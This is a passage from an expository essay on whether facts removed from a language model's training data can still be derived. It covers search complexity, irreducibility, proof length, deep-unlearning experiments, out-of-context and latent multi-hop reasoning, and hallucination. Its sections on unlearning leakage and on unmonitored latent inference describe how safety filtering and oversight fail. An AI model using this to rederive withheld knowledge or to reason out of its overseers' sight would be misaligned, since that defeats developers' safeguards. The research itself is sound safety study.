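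If each check counts as one step, the search without a hint scores about 80 plus the length of a short search program. Including the 20-bit hint adds 20 bits to the program's length and subtracts 20 from the logarithm, so the score stays the same. If the hint is already in the background, the program doesn't have to contain it, and the score falls to about 60.

In an alphabet of 32 letters and digits, each character carries five bits, so the hint fits in four characters and the whole answer in sixteen. Reading the hint would save anyone with the computer in the example nearly 38,000 years, although an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from it, because the test already determines the answer. A short text can therefore be very valuable even if its content is derivable, and a filter that kept everything derivable in principle would keep such texts.

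Levin's measure can give a low score to a fact that a reasoner can't derive. The museum's catalogue number is only about 20 bits long, so a short program can print it, and its score is low. But a reasoner who has never seen the label has no way to tell which number is right. A low score is therefore evidence of derivability only if the reasoner can recognise the answer on reaching it.

When there is a quick test for x, the measure corresponds to an actual procedure, Levin's method. It runs all possible programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length, and tests their outputs. It finds x after roughly 2^Kt steps, not counting the time spent on tests. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, cites Levin's theorem that for problems of this kind some method is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor. The constant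 can be so large that the guarantee has little practical use. The measure also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a long text but can easily exceed 20 bits. The measure is therefore better for showing how a hint and a search trade off than for scoring individual documents.

### Computations without shortcuts

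Searches take a long time when there are many candidates to check, but other computations take a long time because they have many steps and nobody knows how to skip any. Calculating 3⁶⁴ does have a shortcut, since a person can square six times in a row (3, 9, 81, 6,561 and so on) instead of multiplying by three 63 times. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems with complicated behaviour are computationally irreducible, meaning that they allow no such shortcut, even if their rules are very simple.

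The idea that one has to go through every step is too imprecise to use in a proof. Zwirn and Delahaye describe a hypothetical program that computes slightly altered versions of an automaton's states and corrects only the last one. Taken literally, the idea would make this program a counterexample to irreducibility, because it never produces the automaton's own intermediate states, even though it saves no work. But a definition based only on speed would omit the other half of Wolfram's idea, that the intermediate states are unavoidable.

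They therefore start from a program that writes out the states in order, from f(1) through f(n). The process is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) must produce intermediate results from which these states can be recovered with little extra work. They prove from this definition that no computation of the nth state can be faster than the simulation, as Wolfram's phrase suggests.

Zwirn gives an example of a function that he says could well be irreducible, though he does not claim that it is. The function adds up the kth binary digit of 3ᵏ for every k up to n and returns the first digit of the total. There is no obvious way to get the total without working out the digits one by one.

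The number of steps a computation takes also depends on the machine. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To check whether a word reads the same in both directions, a machine with one tape has to move back and forth along it, which takes on the order of n² steps for n letters. A machine with two tapes can copy the word and compare the copies in about n steps. At a million steps a second, a word of a million letters would take the first machine about twelve days and the second a few seconds. Extra tapes can at best reduce the time to about its square root, so they can't turn exponential time into polynomial time. Quantum computers can do so for factoring, as far as anyone knows.

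The way a problem is written down can also affect how easy it is to find a shortcut. Zwirn describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with an easy shortcut and translated its rules into an equivalent form in which the shortcut seemed to disappear. The reverse may also be possible, so a process that looks irreducible may have a shortcut that a better description would reveal.

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, prefer to treat irreducibility as a statement about what people know. Rule 30, a cellular automaton like the one in the earlier example, produces a pattern that looks random, and they knew of nobody who had found a shortcut for it, though this does not prove that none exists. To look for shortcuts, they ran millions of small Turing machines and used a program to guess outputs the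 machines had not yet produced. Given 3, 6, 9, 12, a gap, 18 and 21, the program filled the gap with 15 before the machine had produced that output.

Irreducibility puts a fact out of reach only when deriving it takes more steps than the reasoner can run. A laptop can run the million-step automaton in full, whether or not its rule has a shortcut.

### When an approximate answer will do

Most people who ask about a complicated system don't want to know the state of every part. A one-line formula gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount, although nobody could track the molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how often the large-scale behavior of cellular automata can similarly be predicted without tracking every cell.

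Israeli and Goldenfeld used all the automata of the same simple kind as rule 30. A cell and its two neighbours can show eight patterns of black and white, and a rule sets the cell's next colour for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. For each rule, they tried to replace blocks of cells with single large cells and to find a new rule that describes how the large cells change. This coarse-graining succeeds only if running the original automaton and then replacing the blocks gives the same picture as replacing the blocks in the starting row and then running the new rule. Differences between blocks that become the same large cell must therefore never affect later large cells.

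The cellular automaton rule 146 looks random in detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and treated each group as one large cell, which counted as black only if all three of its cells were black. The large cells obey rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. A black patch therefore loses one large cell from each end at every step. We can work out, without running either automaton, that a patch 100 large cells wide disappears after 50 steps of rule 128, or 150 steps of rule 146.

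Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. They could not tell whether they had lacked the computing power or whether these rules have no coarse version.

One of the 240 was rule 110, which is universal: it can carry out any computation if someone encodes the program in the starting row. A general shortcut for it would speed up all other computations, so Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as irreducible. They still reduced it to rule 0, under which every cell turns white immediately. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so if one large cell stands for five small ones and is black only for that sequence, it will be white at every step after the start.

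The prediction is correct but almost useless, which shows that the total of 240 proves little. Coarse-graining guarantees a consistent new rule, but that rule may be as complicated as the old one or may leave out everything of interest. When Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of rule 110 in sixes and tried to keep more detail, they could only reduce the 64 possible blocks to 63.

Irreducibility therefore does little to protect knowledge that is useful in approximate form. A chemist who wants to know the boiling point of ethanol needs only two or three digits, which can be derived from the average behaviour of the molecules. An encryption key, however, is worthless if one digit is wrong. Much technical knowledge is still useful when slightly wrong, like the boiling point, because a process that works only at one exact setting is hard for anyone to use. Before relying on irreducibility,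 a developer would have to show that no coarse description answers the question a user would ask.

### The same data for different observers

Ordinary information theory doesn't distinguish between observers with different computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose two measures that do. Suppose an observer with a fixed computing budget wants the shortest complete description of some data. The description consists of a model, which captures the patterns, and a record of whatever the model fails to predict. Among the models that run within the budget, the observer chooses the one that makes the total shortest:

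total length = length of the model + length of the record

The length of that model is the data's epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), which measures how much structure this observer can extract. The length of the record is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to this observer.

A program can stretch a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits that look random. An observer with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, then describe the million bits by giving the program and the right seed. If the program meets cryptographers' standard of security against observers with limited computing power, an observer limited to polynomial time would have to record nearly all of the million bits. For that observer, the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero.

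An observer with limited computing power sometimes finds more structure than an unlimited observer needs. In Conway's Game of Life, an observer with enough computing power can apply the rules to every cell and needs no other model. An observer without that power does better to learn that certain shapes, such as "gliders", travel across the grid, and how they behave when they meet. These regularities follow from the rules but aren't stated in them.

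Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a model's loss curve, which shows how many bits the model needs to encode each new token as training proceeds. The area between the curve and its final level approximates the epiplexity. If the loss fell in a straight line from 10 bits to 2 over the first billion tokens and then stayed there, the area would be ½ × 8 × 10⁹, or 4 billion bits, about 500 megabytes. On randomly shuffled pixels, the curve hardly falls and the area is near zero, even though the data have high entropy.

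They apply the idea to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Starting with only the rules of chess, it played about 44 million games in nine hours. It later won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. The rules and the training program are short, so classical information theory implies that the finished AlphaZero contains almost no information. For a player with limited computing power, it contains a great deal of information, and DeepMind's computers derived all of it.

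For filtering, this means that a model can still learn from text that contains no new information in the classical sense, because the text can supply results that the model lacks the compute to derive. Developers can't use the new measures to identify such text. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure and not its relevance to any particular task, so a dangerous manual and a harmless one could score the same.

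### From principle to practice

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". For example, a molecule of ethanol has 26 electrons, each with three coordinates, which makes 78 coordinates in all. Quantum mechanics describes the electrons jointly, with a number for every combination of their positions. With only ten possible values for each coordinate, that makes 10⁷⁸ numbers, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

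Chemists later found the approximate methods Dirac had called for. In the 1960s Walter Kohn and his colleagues proved that a molecule's lowest energy follows from the density of its electrons at each point in space. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, so describing it on the same coarse grid takes a thousand numbers. The proof did not include the exact formula linking density to energy, so chemists use approximate ones, some adjusted to fit measurements. They now routinely calculate properties that no one could calculate in 1929.

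Physicists had to wait for both methods and computers before they could derive the mass of the proton. By 1973 they had the theory of the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. In 2008 Stephan Dürr, Zoltán Fodor and their colleagues replaced continuous space and time with a grid and ran the theory on supercomputers. They did this for several grid spacings and worked out what the results would be as the spacing shrank to zero. They got a mass of 936 million electronvolts, with an uncertainty of about 33. The measured average for the proton and the neutron, which the calculation treated as identical, is 939. The theory does not specify the quarks' masses, so the group had to supply three measured masses of other particles as inputs.

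A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen showed that an unravelled enzyme can refold correctly on its own, which was strong evidence that, in the right surroundings, the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and a computer that checked 10¹² a second would need more than 10²⁸ years to try them all. Proteins often fold in less than a second, so they cannot fold by random search. A simulation can also avoid that search by following the forces between the atoms. In 2011, a group at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins in this way, the largest with 80 amino acids.

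DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 went much further in 2020 without simulating the folding. In a blind test, it predicted the shapes of most proteins to within about the width of an atom. DeepMind had trained it on some 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades, and for each new protein it also compared the sequences of related proteins from other species. AlphaFold used a shortcut learned from the results of other people's experiments, rather than deriving the shapes from the laws of physics and a single sequence. Without those results, a protein's sequence would still have determined its shape, but in 2020 nobody had another method nearly as good for predicting it.

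## How does background knowledge change what can be derived?

AlphaFold could skip an enormous calculation because it had learned from other people's results. Background knowledge can save even more work in pure logic, where there is nothing to measure. The logician George Boolos gave an extreme example in *A curious inference* (1987), where one extra concept shortens a proof from a length no one could write down to a page or two.

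### A concept that shortens a proof

Boolos's argument has five premises, about a function f and a property D:

- f(n, 1) = 2 for every n;
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2 for every x;
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)) for every n and x;
- the number 1 has D;
- if a number has D, so does the next number.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. The function f grows very fast as its first argument increases. While f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, so f(3, 4) = 2^(2^(2^2)) = 65,536. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

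Most readers will see at once that every whole number has D, because they use mathematical induction. Induction is a principle about properties in general, and it isn't among the premises. First-order logic, the standard kind, allows general statements about objects but not about properties. The obvious first-order proof shows that each number has D, one at a time, from 1 to f(5, 5). *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) notes that a proof without reusable lemmas, the kind most automated provers look for, needs on the order of f(5, 5) steps. Lemmas don't shorten the proof enough to make it feasible. Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, describes the shortest proof in a standard first-order system as astronomically long.

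Second-order logic also allows statements about all properties. Call a property inductive if 1 has it and it always passes from a number to the next, and call a number reachable if it has every inductive property. The short proof then goes as follows:

1. D is inductive, so every reachable number has D. It is enough to show that f(5, 5) is reachable.
2. The number 1 is reachable, and so is the successor of any reachable number. So 5 is reachable.
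3. Call n good if f(n, x) is reachable for every reachable x. The number 1 is good, because f(1, x) starts at 2 and rises by 2 whenever x rises by 1.
4. If n is good, so is n + 1. To begin with, f(n + 1, 1) is 2, which is reachable. And if f(n + 1, x) is reachable, so is f(n + 1, x + 1), because it equals f(n, f(n + 1, x)) and n is good.
5. Being good is therefore inductive. Since 5 is reachable, 5 is good, so f(5, 5) is reachable and has D.

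The premises imply the conclusion with or without the new concept, so adding the concept changes only the length of the proof, not whether the conclusion can be derived in principle.

Kurt Gödel had announced a general result of this kind in 1936. First-order arithmetic deals with numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. Let l be the length of a theorem's shortest proof in one of these systems, and k the length of its shortest proof in the system one order lower. As Ketland states the result, for any computable function g there are infinitely many theorems with

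k > g(l)

The function g can be 10^l, or something that grows as fast as Boolos's f. Gödel gave no proof, and Samuel Buss gave the first publicly known one in 1994, according to an abstract on PhilArchive.

A single extra premise can make a proof much shorter. Consider the sentence "No proof of this sentence from the usual axioms of arithmetic has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If a shorter proof existed, the axioms would prove the sentence, but they would also disprove it, because that proof would be a counterexample. A reasoner who may assume that the axioms are consistent can therefore prove the sentence in a few lines. The sentence can also be proved from the axioms alone, by ruling out every shorter candidate, but that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

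A first-order proof with f(5, 5) steps is too long for a faster computer or a 20-bit hint to make any practical difference, but a one-line definition of "inductive" allows a much shorter proof in second-order logic.

In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to automated provers that work in higher-order logic. People had to supply suitable shorthand definitions, but the provers found the necessary lemmas themselves. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* reports that the provers finish in milliseconds when given only the definition of "inductive". The definition was an ordinary hint for these provers, because they could already express it and a long enough search would have reached it. A longer search doesn't help a prover confined to first-order logic and the five premises, because there is no short proof in that system.

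The definition mentions neither f nor D, so a classifier that scored documents by their relevance to Boolos's conclusion would probably not remove it.

### Removing a fact and what implies it

A developer who wants to make a fact underivable has to decide which background knowledge to remove with it. The clearest formal treatment comes from research on unlearning. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, start with a set of facts K and a set of rules R. One of their facts is that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross. One of their rules is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. Let Ω(K, R) be the deductive closure of K under the rules R, which includes K itself. If an unlearning method removes the facts in U, it deeply unlearns a target fact k when

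k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

After a removal set is taken out, the target does not follow from the remaining facts. A removal set is minimal if putting back any one of its facts would make the target derivable again.

To extend their example, suppose the target is that Camila's child is Wyatt, and the model also knows five other facts:

1. Camila's husband is Xavier.
2. Xavier's wife is Camila.
3. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
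4. Wyatt's brother is Owen.
5. Owen's mother is Camila.

What has to go depends on the rules that the reasoner can use:

| Rules | Facts to remove besides the target |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| A husband's children are also his wife's | 1 or 3 |
| Also: brothers have the same mother | 1 or 3, plus 4 or 5 |
| Also: if X's wife is Y, then Y's husband is X | 3 or both 1 and 2, plus 4 or 5 |

With the last rule, removing fact 1 alone no longer blocks the derivation through Camila's marriage, because the reasoner can recover that fact from fact 2. The first two rules aren't always true, since stepchildren and half-brothers exist, but they would still let an attacker make a very good guess.

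The user's own knowledge also affects what can be derived. If the user already knows whom Camila married, deleting facts 1 and 2 from the model achieves nothing. Privacy researchers call this kind of outside knowledge auxiliary information.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules about families. They taught the facts to four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, then used four methods to remove one fact at a time. They measured recall, the share of the best-matching minimal set that a method removed, and accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model kept.

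Removing one fact deeply, so that it cannot be derived from the facts that remain, could require removing more than ten. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answer less likely, could remove a target alone with little damage. But on average over 55 targets, no method reached 0.8 on both recall, which is the share of a minimal set that was removed, and the share of other facts kept. At best, a model with a recall of 0.8 kept 77% of the other facts, so removing one fact also removed roughly 160 others. Even a recall of 0.8 may not be enough, because if a method removes four of the five facts in a minimal set, the target can still be derivable from the fifth and the facts outside the set.

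*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a more selective method. It uses the Harry Potter books, in which a reader can infer from facts about their parents that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The method starts at one end of the target fact and asks the model for related facts, then for facts related to those, until it reaches the other end. It also looks for names that appear in the model's internal activity but not in its answers. Another language model then checks whether each chain of facts supports the target.

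The last step is a minimum cut. Of all the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, it selects the one with the lowest total confidence. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.8 that Arthur is Ginny's father, 0.9 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that Molly is Ginny's mother. Removing the two facts about Ginny's parents breaks both chains. Their total confidence is 1.5, compared with 3.3 for all four facts.

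Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 target facts in two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. The results with gradient ascent were:

| Model and facts removed | Chains broken (0 to 1) | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen, targets only | 0.80 | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen, targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 71% | 87% |
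| Qwen, targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 75% | 89% |
| Gemma, none | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.55 | 89% | 74% |
| Gemma, targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, targets and minimum cut | 0.69 | 91% | 70% |

Gemma's perfect score is misleading. A chain counts as broken once the model wrongly answers a question about any fact in the chain, so a model that can no longer answer questions gets a perfect score. The minimum cut left Gemma able to answer questions, but it also left many of Gemma's chains usable and changed a quarter of Qwen's answers about nearby facts.

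A cut can break only the chains that the search finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a map of relationships built from the books gave 2,794. Forgetting also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2026) found that how much real models leak also depends on the form of inference. It tested models on questions that use a deleted fact as a step in the reasoning, and measured how far unlearning had reduced their accuracy. With one method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell by 63.5% on questions that chain two facts together, but by only 27.6% on questions that reason backwards, from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". With gradient ascent, it fell by 88.6% on the backward questions and by only 33.3% on questions that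 a model can answer by elimination. Some correct answers may not depend on the deleted fact, since a model can know that someone was European without knowing that he was French. But a developer who tests only one form of question could easily and wrongly conclude that a fact has gone.

Part of the damage in these experiments comes from the unlearning methods, which disturb a trained model. Filtering the pretraining data avoids that disturbance, but it can't avoid losing the supporting facts. Developers who filter also have to identify those facts without a list of 48 rules or a map of who is related to whom. Researchers also have to identify the supporting facts when they use unlearning to withhold a known result from a model and test whether it rediscovers the result.

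### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

In the family example, each supporting fact gives definite information about the people involved. A filter may also leave thousands of statements that each reveal very little. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration that a language model can infer a withheld fact from such hints during training.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements about the distance and direction between well-known cities and "City 50337", a code name for Paris. One statement gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. No statement named Paris or mentioned a city within 2,000 km of it. The distance from one known city places City 50337 on a circle, a second distance leaves at most two points, and a third normally identifies the location. The statements were therefore enough to identify City 50337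 for a reasoner who already knew where the other cities are.

Treutlein and colleagues trained the model on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city each code name stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time, without written reasoning or any of the training statements in the prompt. It could also often pick out the typical local food. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, also without written reasoning.

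Models in the same study could often write down a simple function, even x + 883, after training only on its inputs and outputs. Others learned from individual coin flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often stated the bias wrongly, but for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the probabilities they gave to different answers still showed which coin they had seen. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. The models did poorly when the training data mixed two functions without naming either. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that matter for safety.

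The main weakness of the city experiment as evidence about filtering is that it hid only the link between a code name and Paris, while GPT-3.5 had already read a great deal about Paris itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) examined such cases inside Gemma 3 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. In many of them, fine-tuning had roughly the effect of adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, which pushed it towards a general concept. The paper suggests that the model already has the concept and that training merely locates it. If so, we can learn little from these experiments about whether a model could assemble a concept that a filter had removed entirely.

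The effect also depended on how they trained the model. When they adjusted all its layers, it learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere about the hidden cities and functions. It did much better on the functions and somewhat better on the cities when they adjusted a single well-chosen layer.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether GPT-4o could infer a chatbot's name from examples of its answers. They first taught GPT-4o descriptions of three imaginary chatbots: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put examples of one chatbot's answers in the prompt, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked for its name. Only Pangolin's examples clearly led it to the right name. Axolotl's examples made it less likely to say "Axolotl" than it was with no examples.

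Models seem to pick up broad traits more readily. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews 2025 experiments in which models trained on insecure code could report that their code was insecure, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to behave as if it lived in that century. The models already had the concepts "insecure" and "nineteenth-century".

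### Combining facts with and without writing

A simpler test of whether a model can combine facts uses only two. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born, which is a two-hop question because it takes two facts to answer.

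The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, could usually answer if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, even though they could recall each fact perfectly. They succeeded more often when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when they had learned one of the facts in pretraining.

A language model passes each token through its layers in a fixed order. To answer at once, it has to look up "Hay" in an early layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored too early, the model has already passed that layer when it finds the name. This can't be the whole explanation, because chance alone should put the facts in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training different layers on different facts, and the models still failed. Writing "Hay"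 down removes the difficulty, because the model then reads the name as part of its text and can start again from the first layer.

Correct answers to questions about real facts are harder to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it gets the answer without any reasoning. The paper therefore excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

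Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided the problem by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a closest friend and an enemy. For some people, pretraining also included statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. Everyone else appeared only in simple biographies. A model that answered 97% of single-fact questions about this second group answered about 1% of two-hop questions about them. None of the nine ways of adding combined statements about the first group raised that figure above 2%. For the first group, the best mixture raised two-hop accuracy to 76%, even on people who were left out of the later question-answering practice. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2% for both groups, so the models had not learned a general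 way of chaining facts.

These models were small, with 124 to 774 million parameters, plus one Llama-style model about as large as the smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest. Karmim and colleagues argue that size would not change their conclusion, because adding parameters cannot supply a missing training signal. They leave open whether ordinary text, in which related facts often appear together, supplies that signal.

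Results from large models suggest that they can often combine facts they know without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while the older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to work around it and warns of a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

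Greenblatt chose combinations that a model was unlikely to have memorised, but Tesla and radon each appear in many texts that connect them to other things. His results therefore don't contradict the finding about people who never appear in any combined statement. They do show that larger, newer models are much better at combining well-known facts. Extra computation also helped. Gemini's two-hop score rose from 46% to 60% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, although the numbers contained no information about the answer.

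Smaller models can fail to derive a fact even when the prompt contains the premises. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of one of those others, the models did not reliably beat random guessing. The best reached about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Allen-Zhu tested the models straight after pretraining, before the later training that teaches step-by-step reasoning.

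A developer can't rely on a model's difficulty in combining facts without writing out its reasoning, because users can let it write. A company that runs the model on its own computers can monitor this written reasoning, but it can't do so when users run downloaded copies. An inference made during training, like the identification of City 50337, leaves no written record to monitor.

Writing out recalled facts works well when a few definite facts are enough and the model knows which ones to recall. It would be awkward for combining 5,000 noisy distances, because the model would first have to recall them one by one. A two-hop question identifies the facts needed, but a question about how to achieve a desired effect does not, so the model has to choose the relevant knowledge itself. Boolos's problem required a similar choice, and people had to supply the definition before the provers could find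 the proof.

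## When is an observation or experiment needed?

A good definition can shorten a proof, but somebody still has to read the museum's catalogue number from the label. How much a reasoner has to learn by observation depends on how many possibilities its premises leave open and how likely each is.

### Counting the missing information

Suppose the premises leave 1,024 equally likely answers to a question. A yes-or-no measurement has two possible results, so a series of k measurements has at most 2ᵏ possible outcomes and can distinguish at most 2ᵏ answers. To be sure of finding the right one, the reasoner needs

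2ᵏ ≥ 1,024, so k ≥ log₂ 1,024 = 10

Ten bits of information are missing, and each measurement supplies at most one. A reasoner who stops after k measurements, where k is fewer than ten, has to guess, and the chance of guessing right is at most 2ᵏ/1,024. After seven measurements, that is at most one in eight.

Ten yes-or-no measurements are enough to identify one of 1,024 answers only if each one halves the remaining possibilities. The reasoner could number the answers, test whether the right one is above 512, and keep halving the range that remains. Testing the answers one at a time would take about 512 tests on average. The first of those tests will almost certainly be negative, so it supplies only about 0.01 bits on average. Choosing measurements well can therefore reduce the average number needed from about 512 to ten, but no further.

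The number of experiments needed depends on how many bits each one supplies. A measurement that gives the wrong result one time in ten supplies at most 0.53 bits, so the reasoner would need at least about 19 such measurements to get ten bits. A thermometer that can distinguish 1,024 temperatures could supply all ten bits in one reading.

Background knowledge reduces the number of missing bits by making some answers more likely than others. If all 1,024 possible answers are equally likely, ten bits are missing. If the premises instead make one answer 50% likely and split the remaining probability evenly among the other 1,023, about six bits are missing on average.

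### Chaotic systems

Unlike Laplace's intelligence, real reasoners measure the state of the world with some error, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If errors grow tenfold over some period, extending a prediction by that period requires one more correct decimal digit, or about 3.3 bits, in every starting measurement.

The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, as the astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989. According to Laskar, in *Marginal Stability and Chaos in the Solar System*, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres after 100 million years. That last figure is the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the prediction no longer shows where on its orbit the Earth will be. At this rate

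error after t million years ≈ 15 m × 10^(t/10)

To predict the position to within 150 metres after 100 million years, an astronomer would have to know it today to within 15 nanometres. Computing power was not the obstacle, because Laskar's program covered 200 million years in a few hours on a supercomputer.

Laskar (2011) later found a tighter limit on prediction after including the asteroids' pull on one another. Starting data accurate to 15 metres allow predictions about 60 million years ahead. Each further tenfold improvement in accuracy adds only 50,000 years, so data accurate to 15 millimetres would extend the prediction to 60.15 million years.

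The limit for the weather is harder to determine. Meteorologists have long put it at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each, they adjusted the starting data until the forecast matched the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. With 32-bit numbers, they stopped at 14 days because longer forecasts need finer adjustments than those numbers can represent. With 64-bit numbers, they could extend this to 32 days, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

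Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the starting data, so these were not real forecasts. They showed that suitable starting data exist, but it is still unknown whether anyone could find them in advance. Some of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting data to another weather model, the error fell by 21% at most.

Chaos limits detailed predictions much more than general ones. Nobody can say now whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January.

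### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Language models often produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) explain some of them by distinguishing arbitrary facts from systematic ones. An arbitrary fact, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, can't be determined from the training data. A systematic fact follows from rules that a model can learn from other examples. Their example is 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right without having seen those two numbers together.

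Their main result uses a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species that appear only once in the record. Then about 20% of future sightings will probably be of species not yet in the record. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many true facts are missing from it.

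Kalai and Vempala apply this to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often statements occur in real text. They prove that for arbitrary facts

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

If half the reports of people's lunches in the training data appear only once, about half of the lunch reports a calibrated model generates will be made up. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this prediction in controlled experiments and found that hallucination rose with the share of facts seen only once. They also reduced hallucination by deliberately making a model overconfident about facts it had learned well.

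The theorem describes a model that writes freely, so it doesn't imply that a model must invent an answer when asked a question. The model could say that it doesn't know. Anyone who has only the training data lacks the information needed to determine an arbitrary fact. A systematic fact, such as the prime factors of the 617-digit number, can still be too hard to derive in practice.

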